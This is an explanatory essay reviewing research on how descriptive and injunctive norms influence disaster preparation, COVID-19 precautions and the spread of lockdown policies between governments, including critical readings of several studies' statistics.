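An earlier test of this idea was inconclusive, according to a project report in KAKEN, a Japanese database of publicly funded research. About a fifth of the online participants were unreliable, including some bots, which left too few people to tell whether norms backfired among those with negative attitudes. Overall, more people looked at a leaflet if they had first seen a descriptive norm.

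Norm messages sometimes have no effect. In an online game, 1,805 Dutch and Spanish homeowners decided whether to pay for flood protection on an imaginary house, with a small chance of winning up to €650 depending on their choices. Some were told that 70% of earlier players had invested. This should have encouraged many players, who on average guessed that only 46% of others would invest, but investment was almost identical with and without the message. If a surprisingly high figure doesn't encourage people, a low one may not discourage them much either. The researchers didn't test a low figure. An earlier survey had found that only 10% of Dutch homeowners thought their peers expected them to invest, but the researchers left this out of the game because they feared it would backfire.

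Some experiments outside disaster research give one group a high figure for how many people do something and another group a low one. In *Cultural influences on the effects of social norm appeals*, Liu and Lapinski (2024) told 1,449 students in the United States and China that either 80% or 20% of students at their university had acted to reduce food waste. Students who read the higher figure thought such action was more common, and those who thought it more common intended to do more themselves. The message had no other detectable effect on intentions. It changed students' estimates of how common the action was more in China, but the reported size of that effect is hard to accept. A gap of 1.69 points between two equal halves of the Chinese sample would give their estimates a standard deviation of at least about 0.85, and the paper reports 0.63.

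In *Follow or not?*, Zhang, Wang and Wei (2022) asked 529 people in China to imagine an influenza outbreak. Some read that over 75% of people were following health advice, and others that over 75% were not. Average willingness to follow the advice was 9.37 out of 11 in the first group and 8.59 in the second. Reading that most people were not following the advice also made participants feel more at risk, which made them more willing to take precautions. The researchers estimate that this offset about a third of the message's discouraging effect.

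Neither experiment included a group that received no figure. The low figure motivated people less than the high one, but this would also be true if the high figure encouraged people and the low one had no effect. Officials deciding whether to publicise a low figure need to know how it compares with giving no figure.

### Defiance and disbelief

A message can also backfire because people resist being pushed, which psychologists call reactance. For example, a man might stay home because he is tired of officials telling him to leave, whatever his neighbours do. Reactance doesn't explain why someone decides not to bother preparing after learning that few people do, because that person has felt no pressure and may even be relieved.

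Energy reports may have caused reactance in some households. In a 2018 retrospective on their experiment, Schultz and colleagues describe how the company Opower used the same approach in reports to millions of households and cut electricity use by an average of 2–5%. A reanalysis by the economists Costa and Kahn found that use rose among politically conservative households that already used more than the norm, didn't donate to environmental groups and didn't pay for renewable energy. A descriptive norm should have drawn these households towards the average, but they moved further from it. Schultz and colleagues suggest that they wanted to distance themselves from people they saw as a different group.

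Researchers can look for reactance by asking people how a message made them feel. In *The psychological impacts of nudge-based evacuation advisories*, Tanaka and Takehashi (2022) measured guilt and a sense of outside pressure as well as intentions to evacuate. Studies of messages that say few people prepare could do the same.

Some people may not believe the figure. Disbelief probably doesn't explain Liu and Lapinski's results, because students rated the messages' believability at about 4 out of 5 whichever figure they read.

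An Israeli experiment shows how hard it can be to tell disbelief from a reasonable change of mind. In *The influence of new information that contradicts common knowledge about earthquake preparedness*, Gesser-Edelsburg, Zemach and colleagues (2021) told some of their 834 participants that earthquake damage depends on building strength and soil as well as location. This made people in low-risk areas more willing to prepare and people in high-risk areas less willing. Two reactions, neither related to what other people do, could explain the decrease in high-risk areas. People there may have rejected information that contradicted what they thought they knew, or some may have believed it and reasonably concluded that a sturdy house made them safer than they had thought.

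### What officials could say instead

One option is to combine the low figure with evidence of approval, such as by saying that only one household in five has a plan but most residents think every household should. The happy faces in San Marcos are the most direct evidence that this combination works. Hearing about approval can also help by itself, at least in changing opinions. *Do social norms affect support for earthquake-strengthening legislation?* (Vinnell, Milfont and McClure, 2019) found that people in Wellington, New Zealand, supported such a law more after learning that 76% of residents approved of it. But supporting a law is much easier than strengthening a house. Officials also need real approval to report, and in the Dutch survey only a quarter of homeowners thought their peers would approve if they invested in flood protection.

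Officials can also report a rising trend, which researchers call a dynamic norm. In 2017 the psychologists Sparkman and Walton tested this in a café. Some customers read that 30% of Americans had started to limit how much meat they ate, and others read that 30% limited it. The first group, whose message suggested that more people would soon join in, was about twice as likely to order a meatless lunch. Schultz and colleagues note that a low but fast-growing share can motivate people while a high but falling one does not, though they describe this research as just beginning. Hiroshima Prefecture could have used such a message while the share of residents who had checked their shelter was climbing. Nobody seems to have tested dynamic norms on disaster preparation, and ordering lunch is a far smaller commitment than evacuating.

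Choosing a nearer reference group is less reliable. In a well-known hotel experiment, guests reused their towels more after reading about people who had stayed in the same room than after reading about guests in general. But that message reported a majority, and a low figure for a nearer group might be more discouraging. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, with a gap of 1.06 points between the high and low norms when the figures described the city's residents but only 0.50 when they described family, friends, neighbours and colleagues. People apparently felt in more danger when those close to them ignored the advice. This makes sense for influenza, which people catch from each other, but a neighbour's failure to prepare doesn't make an earthquake more likely. For earthquakes, a nearer group would probably help only if most of its members had prepared.

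The simplest remedy is to leave out the figure. The most successful sign in the Petrified Forest asked people not to take the wood. Officials can also make a request more personal without mentioning a norm, though the gain may be small. Nautilus' *How to Really Convince People to Prepare for Climate Disasters* describes wildfire emails to customers of an Australian bank, some of which named the customer's suburb in the subject line. About 55% of those were opened, compared with 53% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers called the overall impact modest. Another option when few people prepare is a message like Hiroshima's, about evacuees who followed others.

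For most campaigns, it seems safest to leave out how few people prepare. Where a survey has found that people approve of preparing, that is worth mentioning. If the number of people preparing is rising, saying so is promising enough to test.

### Honesty

Officials must not say that most people prepare when most don't, even if the false claim would save lives. Liu and Lapinski made up both of the figures they gave students, with an ethics board's approval, and explained the deception afterwards. A county can't explain a deception to a whole town after a hurricane. If residents found out, they might also doubt the next evacuation order.

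Accurate figures can also mislead. The park's figure of 14 tons may have been correct, but Cialdini and colleagues note that fewer than 5% of visitors take wood. With about a million visitors a year, that could still be nearly 50,000 people. The park could have truthfully said that more than 95% of visitors leave the wood alone. Officials who want to discourage a behavior should check whether it is common before they describe it as a widespread problem.

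Officials face a similar choice with preparation, because the share of people who prepare depends on what counts as preparing. If 80% of households own a torch and 20% have a plan, officials can honestly report the torch figure, but they would mislead people by announcing on that basis that most households are prepared. A trend can also mislead, since a rise from 1% to 2% is a doubling but leaves almost everyone unprepared.

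In *Conceptual Framework of Nudge Approach for Disaster Risk Reduction*, Nakano, Yamori and Culau argue against both accepting nudges unconditionally and rejecting them outright. Leaving a low preparedness figure off a poster is a reasonable compromise as long as officials don't conceal it. Emergency planners and the legislators who decide how much to spend on shelters need to know that four households in five have no plan, and officials should tell any resident who asks.

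## How perceived behaviour of others affected protection against COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic produced far more evidence on norms and protective action than hurricanes or fires have, though much of it is weak. Most studies were either correlational surveys or randomized surveys of what people intended to do. The few trials in which someone else observed or reported people's behaviour deserve the most weight, because people greatly overstated their own precautions. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) cites a phone survey in rural Kenya in which 88% of respondents said they wore masks in public. Observers there saw only about 10% doing so.

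### What people said about their friends and their masks

In spring 2020, Tunçgenç, El Zein and colleagues (2021), in *Social influence matters*, asked 6,675 people in 115 countries how closely they followed local distancing advice and how closely they thought others did. The best predictor of a person's own adherence was the perceived adherence of their close circle, the people they would turn to for comfort or advice (typically about four). When people rated their circle's adherence one standard deviation higher, they rated their own 0.38 standard deviations higher, after adjustment for factors such as age and the strictness of local rules. The figure for their own approval of the rules was 0.31. In a separate analysis, the figure for their circle's approval was only 0.05, so the circle's behaviour seemed to matter much more than its approval.

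Tunçgenç and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have assumed their friends behaved like them, but think it more likely that friends really did influence them, because other studies had found similar links. At least one of the studies they cite was also a survey of people's own reports, so it can't show which explanation is right. The reflection problem applies too, and most participants were educated young women.

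Masks were voluntary in Japan, yet people wore them more than in most countries. In late March 2020, Nakayachi, Ozaki and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people there for *Why Do Japanese People Use Masks Against COVID-19* (2020), asking how often they wore a mask and about six possible reasons for wearing one. The strongest predictor of mask use was agreement that seeing others in masks made them think they should wear one, with a standardized coefficient of 0.44. Relief from anxiety came next at 0.16. The coefficient for belief that a mask protected the wearer was only 0.06, and the one for belief that it protected others was slightly negative.

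This is weaker evidence of conformity than it looks. Nakayachi and colleagues didn't ask how many people respondents saw wearing masks, so they didn't measure a descriptive norm. Someone who thinks everybody should always wear a mask would also agree that they should wear one when others do. Belief in protection correlated at 0.32 with mask wearing before adjustment for the other reasons. If people felt relieved by wearing a mask, or obliged to wear one, because they thought masks worked, the adjustment would hide much of the effect of that belief.

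### Telling people how many others would be vaccinated

*Providing normative information increases intentions to accept a COVID-19 vaccine* (Moehring, Collis and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger study, with 484,239 Facebook users in 23 countries. Between October 2020 and March 2021, the researchers told participants what share of people in their country said they would take a vaccine, wear a mask or keep their distance. They randomly chose which behaviour each person read about, and whether the person saw the figure before or after answering questions about their own intentions.

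Some participants read how many people would take a vaccine. Others read how many "may" take one, a larger figure that included people who had answered "don't know". The first version raised vaccination intentions by 0.033 points on a five-point scale, and the second raised them by 0.039. The second version moved about 1.6% of people up to at least "probably" and 1.9% up to "definitely".

Moehring and colleagues also followed 1,350 Americans to see who was vaccinated some weeks later. Their results imply a vaccination rate 23.1 percentage points higher for people who moved from "unsure" to "probably", and 17.2 points higher for those who moved from "probably" to "definitely". If the people who responded to the message behaved like others who gave the same answers, the expected gain would be about

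0.016 × 0.231 + 0.019 × 0.172 = 0.007,

or seven extra vaccinations for every 1,000 people who saw the message. The gain is small, but so is the cost of the message.

Carey, Keirns and colleagues (2022), in *Minimal effects from injunctive norm and contentiousness treatments on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*, tested an injunctive norm instead. They told people in Britain, Canada and the US state of New Hampshire how many of their compatriots thought people should get vaccinated, and found no measurable effect on vaccination intentions. The British results are compatible with an effect anywhere from −0.06 to 0.10 on a six-point scale. That range easily includes an effect as small as the one Moehring and colleagues found in their larger experiment, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

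In Japan, Ohtake and two colleagues tested three vaccination messages in March 2021 on people aged 65 to 74 and 25 to 34. One message was that seven to eight out of ten people of the same age would accept the vaccine. It strengthened the intentions of older people who already meant to be vaccinated, but may have weakened the intentions of older people who didn't. Japanese participants who disliked the idea of preparing for disasters had responded similarly to norms. A message much like Hiroshima's, that getting vaccinated can encourage others to do the same, worked better with reluctant older people and increased the number who wanted the vaccine. The loss version of this message, that others might not get vaccinated if the reader didn't, mainly strengthened existing intentions.

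None of the three messages had a significant effect on the younger group. Ohtake describes another Japanese experiment, with 6,232 people aged 15 to 59, in which a social norm message motivated people in their teens and twenties, though the effect was very small.

In *Effective but fragile?*, Sasaki, Kurokawa and Ohtake (2021) tested whether appeals to altruism and self-interest reduced contact between people in Japan. They showed 4,241 people the same messages four times between April and August 2020 and asked them what they had done in the past week. Only one of the five messages reduced contact with others. It said that taking precautions would protect the lives of people close to the reader. Over a holiday week in early May, it raised a seven-point index of avoiding contact by 0.07, mainly among people who had been going out more. By June the effect had disappeared, although participants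 had seen the message again.

Even the brief effect could be due to chance, since the researchers tested five messages. Among people who were already staying at home, those who read this message became somewhat less careful about other precautions. None of the messages mentioned what other people were doing, so the experiment provides little evidence about norms. It is still a reason to doubt that a message that works once will keep working for months.

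### Correcting false beliefs about others

Early in the pandemic, 98% of people in a Mozambican survey supported social distancing, but on average they guessed that only 69% of others in their community did. Allen, Mahumane and colleagues tested whether correcting this underestimate would change behaviour (*Correcting Misperceptions about Support for Social Distancing to Combat COVID-19*, 2024). They telephoned 2,117 households in 76 communities and told a random group how widespread local support was.

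A woman who learns that more of her neighbours support distancing than she thought might keep her distance to fit in, which is normative influence. She might instead relax because so many others are being careful. Economists call this free-riding, a case of payoff interdependence. Or she might reason that if cases are this high despite everyone's care, the virus must be more contagious than she had thought. This is informational influence, and it should be strongest where there are many cases.

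The message's average effect was close to zero. It reduced distancing in districts with few cases, but in the district with the most cases it raised the share of people distancing by 9.2 percentage points, from about 13%. This fits the theory, but the study covered only seven districts, which may have differed in other ways. *Correcting Perceived Social Distancing Norms to Combat COVID-19*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that experts surveyed beforehand had expected the message to increase distancing.

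Many participants also had no false belief left for the message to correct. In the survey just before the message, 51% already thought that every household in their community supported distancing, up from 35% in the first survey.

Allen and colleagues measured behaviour more carefully than most studies. When asked directly, 95% of people said they followed the government's advice on distancing. Only 8% passed a stricter test, which required that they report more precautions than the typical participant and that others in the community confirm they kept their distance. If distancing was inconsistent, people who guessed that support was low may have been judging by what they saw. This resembles pluralistic ignorance, although most people recognised that a majority supported distancing and only underestimated how large it was.

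People didn't always underestimate others' support for vaccination. British participants in the study by Carey and colleagues guessed on average that 79% of people wanted others to be vaccinated, and the true figure was about 81%. Canadians guessed 71%, and the true figure was 70%. In the 23-country experiment, many people gave estimates below the national rate of vaccine acceptance, but they were asked about their own community, where acceptance may have been lower.

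Reading the national figure raised people's estimates of how many others would accept a vaccine. It also raised intentions to get vaccinated among those who had guessed too low, but their response wasn't reliably larger than that of people who had guessed too high. Intentions showed no sign of falling among people who had guessed too high, which is some reassurance for officials who want to publish an accurate majority figure.

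### Masks in Bangladesh

The best evidence on behaviour comes from a trial by Abaluck and colleagues involving 342,183 adults in 600 villages in rural Bangladesh. They paired similar villages and randomly chose one from each pair for an eight-week mask-promotion campaign, starting between November 2020 and January 2021. Plain-clothes observers in markets, mosques, tea stalls and main roads counted the adults whose masks covered both mouth and nose. In the 572 villages that the researchers analysed, 42.3% of adults wore masks properly in villages with the campaign, compared with 13.3% in those without it.

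The campaign offered every household in its villages free masks and information, which could have raised mask wearing without any social influence. The table lists the parts of the campaign that relied on other people's example or opinion, or on concern for their welfare.

| Part of the campaign | How the researchers tested it | Effect on mask wearing |
|---|---|---|
| Local leaders wore masks, and imams spoke in favour of them | Only as part of the whole campaign | Unknown |
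| Promoters asked people without masks to put one on | Comparison with an earlier pilot that had no promoters | About 19 points (interval 5 to 33) |
| Households put up signs saying that they wore masks | Random choice of villages | None detected |
| Households promised aloud to wear masks | Random choice of households | None detected |
| The village could win a certificate or $190 if over 75% of adults wore masks | Random choice of villages | None detected |
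| Messages stressed protecting others instead of oneself | Random choice of households | None detected |

The door signs were meant to create a norm by making each household's commitment public, but they had no measurable additional effect, possibly because neighbours could already see who was wearing a mask. The promoters seem to have mattered most. When a stranger in a market asks someone to put on a mask, the request probably works more through embarrassment than through evidence about the virus, so this looks like normative influence. The pilots took place at different times and in different places, so the estimate of 19 points is much less certain than the overall rise of 29.

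Experts at the World Health Organization and the World Bank had predicted almost the opposite. Most expected promises, incentives and text messages to increase mask wearing, and expected promoters to have no additional effect. Text reminders also made no detectable difference.

It isn't clear how far villagers copied one another. Because the researchers assigned whole villages to the campaign, the 29-point rise in mask wearing includes any imitation, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of free masks and promoters. Villages where few people had worn masks beforehand reached about the same level (41.9%) as those where more had (42.6%). If people had been waiting for enough others to wear masks, one might expect a larger gap. Three to four months after the campaign, mask wearing was still 10 points higher than in the comparison villages. A new norm could explain this, but so could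 habit or a supply of free masks.

The trial's best-known result, a fall of about 9.5% in symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests, is more contested. *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial* finds that the number of people enrolled differed greatly between the two groups, and attributes this to staff knowing which villages had the campaign. The observers who counted masks could also recognise the campaign's masks, but bias alone is unlikely to explain the 29-point gap in mask wearing.

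### Deciding once and deciding every day

A family usually decides within a day or two whether to flee a hurricane, and it can't easily tell which neighbours have decided to stay. In a pandemic, people decide on every trip to the shops, for months, whether to wear a mask, and they can see who else is wearing one. They therefore learn little from a message about how many people wear masks, and may not believe it if it conflicts with what they see.

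Moehring and colleagues suggest this is one reason their figures had mixed effects on intentions to wear masks and no significant effect on intentions to keep a distance. They also point out that people had made these choices many times, so fewer were undecided about them than about a vaccine that most couldn't yet get. The distancing figure is also a poor test because it didn't detectably change what people believed others were doing.

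Repeating a behaviour also gives a norm time to become established. In focus groups described in *Public perspectives on COVID-19 public health and social measures* (2024), Japanese participants thought a law requiring masks was unnecessary because almost everyone already wore them. An evacuation is too short for such a habit to form, so officials can rely on one only if people have developed it through earlier drills, as the pupils of Kamaishi had.

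Unlike evacuating from a flood, wearing a mask or getting vaccinated makes other people a little safer, which gives them less reason to protect themselves. Free-riding may therefore have weakened the effect of norms on mask-wearing and vaccination in a way that wouldn't apply to evacuation.

An American pharmacy chain urged customers to get a flu jab because 63% of their friends hadn't. The message relied on the logic of free-riding, since a person has more reason to get vaccinated if few friends are immune. But Moehring and colleagues note that such a message may fail because it also affects what people see as normal. Announcing that few households have an emergency plan carries the same risk.

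### Whose behaviour counted

In the United States, Democrats were generally more likely than Republicans to wear masks, so people with different politics often saw different behaviour among their friends. Moehring and colleagues cite research using mobility data which found that Americans' movement varied with their party and the news they followed, and was affected by the behaviour of their social connections. The party differences alone don't show that people copied their political allies, since members of a party also tended to hear the same claims about the virus and live under similar rules.

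In the survey by Tunçgenç and colleagues, the perceived adherence of fellow citizens predicted a person's own adherence only among those who felt completely at one with their country, which they showed by choosing a picture in which the circles for themselves and the country fully overlapped. Even in this group the link was weak (about 0.06). Someone who feels closer to a party than to the country may pay little attention to a national figure for adherence.

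A national figure can also fail to match what anyone sees around them. Suppose a hypothetical country has two parties of equal size, and 90% of the first party's supporters and 50% of the second's wear masks. An announcement that 70% of people wear masks would be accurate, but it would understate the norm in the first party and overstate it in the second. The second party's supporters might disbelieve the figure, or take it as a description of their opponents and move further from the norm, as some conservative households apparently did when they received reports on their neighbours' electricity use. Officials could publish a separate figure for each party, but the lower one might backfire.

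## How lockdowns spread between governments in 2020

In early 2020, governments were watching each other's responses to COVID-19. China sealed off Wuhan on 23 January, and few governments elsewhere did anything comparable for the next month. Italy closed off a group of northern towns in late February and extended its lockdown to the whole country on 9 March. The World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. Within about a week, Denmark, Norway, Spain and France had closed their schools, and Britain announced a lockdown on 23 March.

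American states moved almost as closely together. California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order on 19 March. According to *Following the Science?* (Murray and Murray, 2022), 42 of the 50 governors had issued one by 7 April, and more than half of the orders came in the six days from 23 to 28 March.

### Policy diffusion

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's adoption of a policy makes others more likely to adopt it. Saam, Friedrich and Engelhardt (2022), in *The value conflict between freedom and security*, list four channels that researchers usually propose: learning, competition, coercion and emulation (or imitation).

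A government learns when it sees that a policy has worked elsewhere, which is informational influence. It competes when it acts to avoid losing out to others, which is a form of payoff interdependence. For example, a governor might keep shops open to attract customers from a closed state next door. Coercion is pressure from someone with power or money. Saam and colleagues suggest that WHO recommendations may have put this kind of pressure on poorer countries when international bodies offered funding alongside them.

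A government imitates others when it adopts a policy because they did, whether or not the policy worked for them. One likely reason is fear of blame, since a minister can more easily defend a decision that other countries also made. Israel's finance minister, Moshe Kahlon, predicted a national inquiry and said nobody would want to explain the deaths to it.

Learning from neighbours' results can't explain much of the spread of lockdowns in mid-March. COVID-19 deaths usually occur some weeks after infection, so nobody could yet see what the Danish or Spanish closures had achieved. In Wuhan, however, reported new cases had almost stopped by then. Governments may therefore have learned from China that a lockdown could work, but taken their timing from countries nearby.

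### Thirty-six countries and five policies

*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) tracked five nationwide policies in 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 15 January to 30 March. The policies were closing schools, closing workplaces, cancelling public events, restricting movement within the country, and running public information campaigns. Four of the five spread to about 80% of the countries within two weeks in March, although the countries differed widely in their hospitals, their populations and how far the virus had spread.

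The researchers used event-history analysis, which estimates how likely a government that hasn't yet adopted a policy is to adopt it on a given day. This daily rate, or hazard, is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + ...).

Here *t* is the number of days since the country's first confirmed case, *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline rate, and each *x* is a number describing the country. Raising an *x* by one multiplies the hazard by exp(*b*), the hazard ratio. A ratio above 1 means that countries with a higher *x* adopt faster.

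| One unit more of | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Countries in the same region that had already adopted the policy | 1.32 (95% interval 1.13 to 1.54) |
| Electoral democracy, on a 100-point index | 0.94 (0.88 to 1.00) |
| Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 0.70 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 0.10, but very uncertain |

For each government in a region such as northern Europe that had already adopted a policy, the rate of adoption among the region's other governments was 32% higher. A government in a region where five others had closed their schools was therefore about four times (1.32⁵) as likely to close its own on a given day as one in a region where none had. The number of earlier adopters also predicted faster adoption when Sebhatu and colleagues analysed each policy separately.

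Stronger democracies were slower to act but responded more to their neighbours. Based on the published estimates, each earlier adopter raised the rate of adoption by roughly 16% in a country that scored 70 for democracy and by roughly 50% in one that scored 90.

Domestic deaths were a poor predictor of how quickly countries adopted lockdowns. The estimate links more deaths to slower adoption, but it is too uncertain to establish that pattern. Using confirmed cases instead did not change the main results. Hospital capacity mattered more than the researchers' conclusions suggest, since countries with two more beds per 1,000 people adopted lockdowns at about half the rate. Governments with fewer beds had more reason to fear that the virus would overwhelm their hospitals, so governments seem to have paid some attention to their own circumstances.

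### The same news in every capital

All of this could have happened without any government copying another. By the second week of March, every health ministry in Europe knew that hospitals in Lombardy were running out of intensive-care beds. The WHO's declaration reached them all on the same day. On 16 March Imperial College London published a forecast that recommended distancing by the whole population, isolating cases, and closing schools and universities, and politicians cited it widely. Many national pandemic plans already provided for school closures, as Saam and colleagues point out, so a government that closed its schools may only have been following its own plan.

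Plümper and Neumayer argue in *The Politics of Covid-19 Containment Policies in Europe* that governments knew too little about the virus to see how they could avoid a collapse like northern Italy's without a fairly strict lockdown. If lockdown was the only option that looked safe, governments could have chosen it without following each other's example.

Exponential growth also brings the dates closer together. Suppose infections double every three days and every government closes when its own country reaches the same number per head. A country with a tenth as many infections as its neighbour gets there after

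3 × log₂10 ≈ 10 days.

Countries whose epidemics differed tenfold in size would therefore still close within ten days of each other, even if each government looked only at its own figures. Governments that acted on forecasts might close within an even shorter span, and before many people had died. Sebhatu and colleagues suggest that deaths may have been such a poor predictor of closures because many closures were preventive.

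Their model isn't well suited to ruling out that governments, like neighbours on a flooding street, were reacting to a shared danger rather than imitating one another. It counts days from each country's first case, so 15 March might be day 50 in one country and day 17 in another. The number of earlier adopters can only rise, and it jumped in mid-March, when every government was hearing the same news, so its estimated effect could partly reflect the date. The main results held when the researchers added a term for the period after the WHO's declaration, but they left it out of the main analysis because it overlapped heavily with other variables. A single term also can't capture alarm that grew from one day to the next.

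### Following particular governments

In the OECD study, adoptions within a country's region predicted its own adoption better than adoptions across the whole OECD did. This is some evidence that governments imitated others in their region rather than all reacting to the same global news. But the virus also spread regionally, and official case counts measured that spread badly.

Ties that have little to do with geography are more informative about whether governments copied each other. Mistur, Givens and Matisoff (2020), in *Contagious COVID-19 Policies*, used daily data from many countries and found that governments mimicked political peers and countries that shared their language, as well as geographic neighbours. Givens and Mistur found that nationalist governments emulated each other, even after accounting for domestic circumstances and ties of language, trade, geography and politics.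 There is no obvious reason why the virus would spread more readily between countries with nationalist governments. But such governments may judge the same news in the same way without copying each other, just as cautious friends may each decide to flee a storm.

Curini, Daniele and Stanig (2025), in *Decision-Making in the Dark*, followed OECD countries from January 2020 to March 2022. They found that governments tended to tighten restrictions in the days after their neighbours did, but found no discernible effect when neighbours relaxed theirs. One of the researchers reports in a summary for ECAEF, *Policy emulation and government intervention*, that a typical change in neighbours' strictness had about twice the effect on a government's own restrictions as a typical change in domestic deaths.

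A shared epidemic rises and falls, so on its own it should lead neighbouring governments to both tighten and loosen restrictions together. The one-sided pattern is therefore hard to explain without some imitation, unless neighbouring epidemics rose more closely in step than they fell. Fear of blame would produce this pattern, because a minister who reopens early risks being blamed for the next outbreak. The study also covers several waves, so news from a single fortnight can't explain the result. According to ECAEF, governments followed the nearest countries rather than the most successful ones, which looks more like imitation than learning.

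Governments probably copied each other to some extent, but these studies don't show how much. The 32% figure for each earlier adopter probably reflects a good deal of shared alarm as well as copying. Cabinet minutes might help, if they recorded what ministers intended to do before they heard about a neighbour's closure.

### American governors

Evidence from the United States gives less support to imitation between neighbours. It should offer a cleaner test, because the 50 governors were hearing the same national news and could each decide separately. Murray and Murray estimated how several factors changed a governor's daily chance of issuing a stay-at-home order, which averaged about 2.8% among states that had not yet acted.

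| Factor (change of one standard deviation) | Change in the daily chance of an order |
|---|---|
| Stage of an S-shaped curve of adoption over time | 3.3 points |
| Democratic share of the 2016 presidential vote | 1.9 points |
| Democratic governor | 1.2 points |
| Unemployment | 1.2 points |
| Neighbouring states with orders | 0.7 points |
| Deaths per intensive-care bed | 0.4 points |

On an S-shaped curve, a few states act early, most follow in quick succession and some come late. Murray and Murray treat this curve as a sign that governors learned from earlier adopters, and conclude that influences from outside the state mattered most. The same curve would also appear if alarm grew across the country and each governor acted independently on reaching a personal threshold. The effect of neighbouring states is more direct evidence, but it fell just short of statistical significance. *Policy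 diffusion in federal systems during a state of emergency* (Elhadad and Sommer, 2022) found no association between how fast a state locked down and how fast its neighbours had.

Party differences are much clearer. All 24 Democratic governors issued a stay-at-home order, compared with 18 of the 26 Republicans. Adolph, Amano and colleagues (2020), in *Pandemic Politics*, studied when governors adopted five kinds of distancing policy and found that party mattered far more than the number of reported cases. However, Elhadad and Sommer found that states where more people approved of President Trump locked down faster, although Trump had played down the disease.

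Governors may have followed others in their own party, or they may have shared their party's view of the danger. Either might help explain why neighbouring states' orders had so little effect overall, since governors of neighbouring states often belong to different parties. In Europe, by contrast, Plümper and Neumayer found that party politics explained almost nothing about policy during the first wave in 26 democracies. It did matter in later waves, but countries with right-leaning prime ministers had stricter policies.

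### Sweden

Sweden's government mostly didn't follow its neighbours' closures. Denmark announced school closures on 11 March, Norway on 12 March and Finland on 16 March. Sweden banned large gatherings and recommended distance teaching for older students, but kept primary schools, shops and restaurants open. By the end of March it had adopted only one of the four nationwide restrictions in the OECD study.

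Sweden did not lock down, although its officials had seen the same pictures from Lombardy as other governments, could read the same forecasts, and had watched neighbouring countries close. Neither the news nor the example of other governments was therefore enough to make every competent government lock down. In terms of a threshold model, more governments would have had to lock down before Sweden did, and perhaps no number would have been enough.

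Sweden's institutions may have contributed to its decision not to lock down. The Swedish constitution has no peacetime state of emergency, and ministers usually leave such decisions to expert agencies. But Plümper and Neumayer cite research which concluded that culture and institutions can't fully explain why Sweden differed from its neighbours, because Denmark, Finland and Norway share much of its administrative tradition.

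By the summer of 2020, Sweden's death rate from COVID-19 was several times that of its Nordic neighbours, but lower than those of Britain, Italy and Spain, which had all locked down. The Nordic comparison is the better one because those countries are more alike. It suggests that Sweden would have saved lives that spring by following its neighbours into lockdown in March, though one country's experience isn't enough to estimate how many.

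### How one state's closure changed another's results

Governments also had practical reasons to care what others did. Holtz, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19*, combined phone locations from 2,502 American counties with data on Facebook friendships and the dates of stay-at-home orders. If all the states with close travel or friendship ties to a given state issued orders, people in that state visited 13% fewer places. Orders in about 36% of those states had as much effect as the state's own order, which implies that its own order cut visits by about 4.7% (0.36 × 13).

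This payoff interdependence can discourage a government from following. On these figures, a governor who wanted people to visit 10% fewer places would need no order once 77% of the connected states had acted. But when only one of two counties had an order, travel from that county to the other rose by 0.55%, and it fell only when both had orders. In a simple model by Holtz and colleagues, some states adopt stricter rules than they would otherwise need, to make up for lax ones elsewhere. States that failed to coordinate could be up to 69% worse off in the model, though this depends on the assumed cost of restrictions.

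To test whether people were responding to their friends' behaviour, the researchers used the same approach as the flood insurance studies, looking at things that kept only the friends at home, such as rain in a distant county. They estimated that a 3.0% fall in the number of places visited by people in socially connected counties led to a 5.6% fall in the county itself. The direction is plausible, but the size is hard to accept because if every county responded that strongly to the others, a small fall would keep growing as it passed back and forth.

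The estimates for state orders also need caution, because they don't adjust for deaths or hospital admissions. Movement in Florida appeared to depend more on New York's order than on any other state's. People in Florida may have stayed at home because their friends in New York did, but they had also seen the news about New York's hospitals.

### Whether copying helped

Copying other governments' lockdowns probably saved lives where governments would otherwise have waited for deaths at home. When infections double every three days, locking down six days earlier means doing so with a quarter as many people infected. The benefit depends on how long each government would have waited on its own, which nobody knows.

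Copying also brought strict measures to places where the virus had barely arrived. Sebhatu and colleagues worry that some countries closed too early, suffered badly as a result and then struggled to keep restrictions going once people were tired of them. Governments that copied a neighbour's timing also couldn't assume they would get the same results. *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach, 2022) compared 40 countries in the first wave and found that restrictions had been more effective in some, such as Switzerland, New Zealand and Iceland, than in others, such as Singapore, South Africa and France.

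Reopening didn't spread between governments the way closing did, and this may have done more harm than the early rush to close. ECAEF, a free-market foundation, published an argument that governments kept restrictions for too long, and that long school closures in particular harmed children's learning. The diffusion study supports part of this, since governments that copied only tightening would tend to end up stricter than their own epidemics required. But it can't show how strict they should have been, and some governments that reopened quickly had to close again.

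Governments also introduced several measures at once, in the same few weeks as their neighbours, so researchers had few comparisons to show which measures worked. Sweden provided one of the few contrasts. According to Plümper and Neumayer, European governments and opposition parties had learned by the autumn of 2020 that different strategies could keep the pandemic manageable, and they began to argue about individual restrictions.

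## Why organizations copy each other when risks are uncertain

Companies, universities and sports leagues also watch each other in a crisis. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Japanese firms asked a consultant in Tokyo many questions about what other firms were doing and how to respond, according to *Peer conformity and competition shape how business managers evaluate withdrawals from Russia* (Davis, Li and Miyano, 2024).

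The best-known explanation comes from *The iron cage revisited*, an essay by the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000), first published in 1983. They describe three kinds of pressure that make organizations alike. Coercive pressure comes from whoever has power over an organization, such as a government or a major customer. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because lawyers or hospital managers with the same training bring the same ideas of good practice wherever they work. (This is narrower than normative influence, which covers any copying for approval.) Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads organizations to copy each other. DiMaggio and Powell call the process by which this copying makes them alike mimetic isomorphism.

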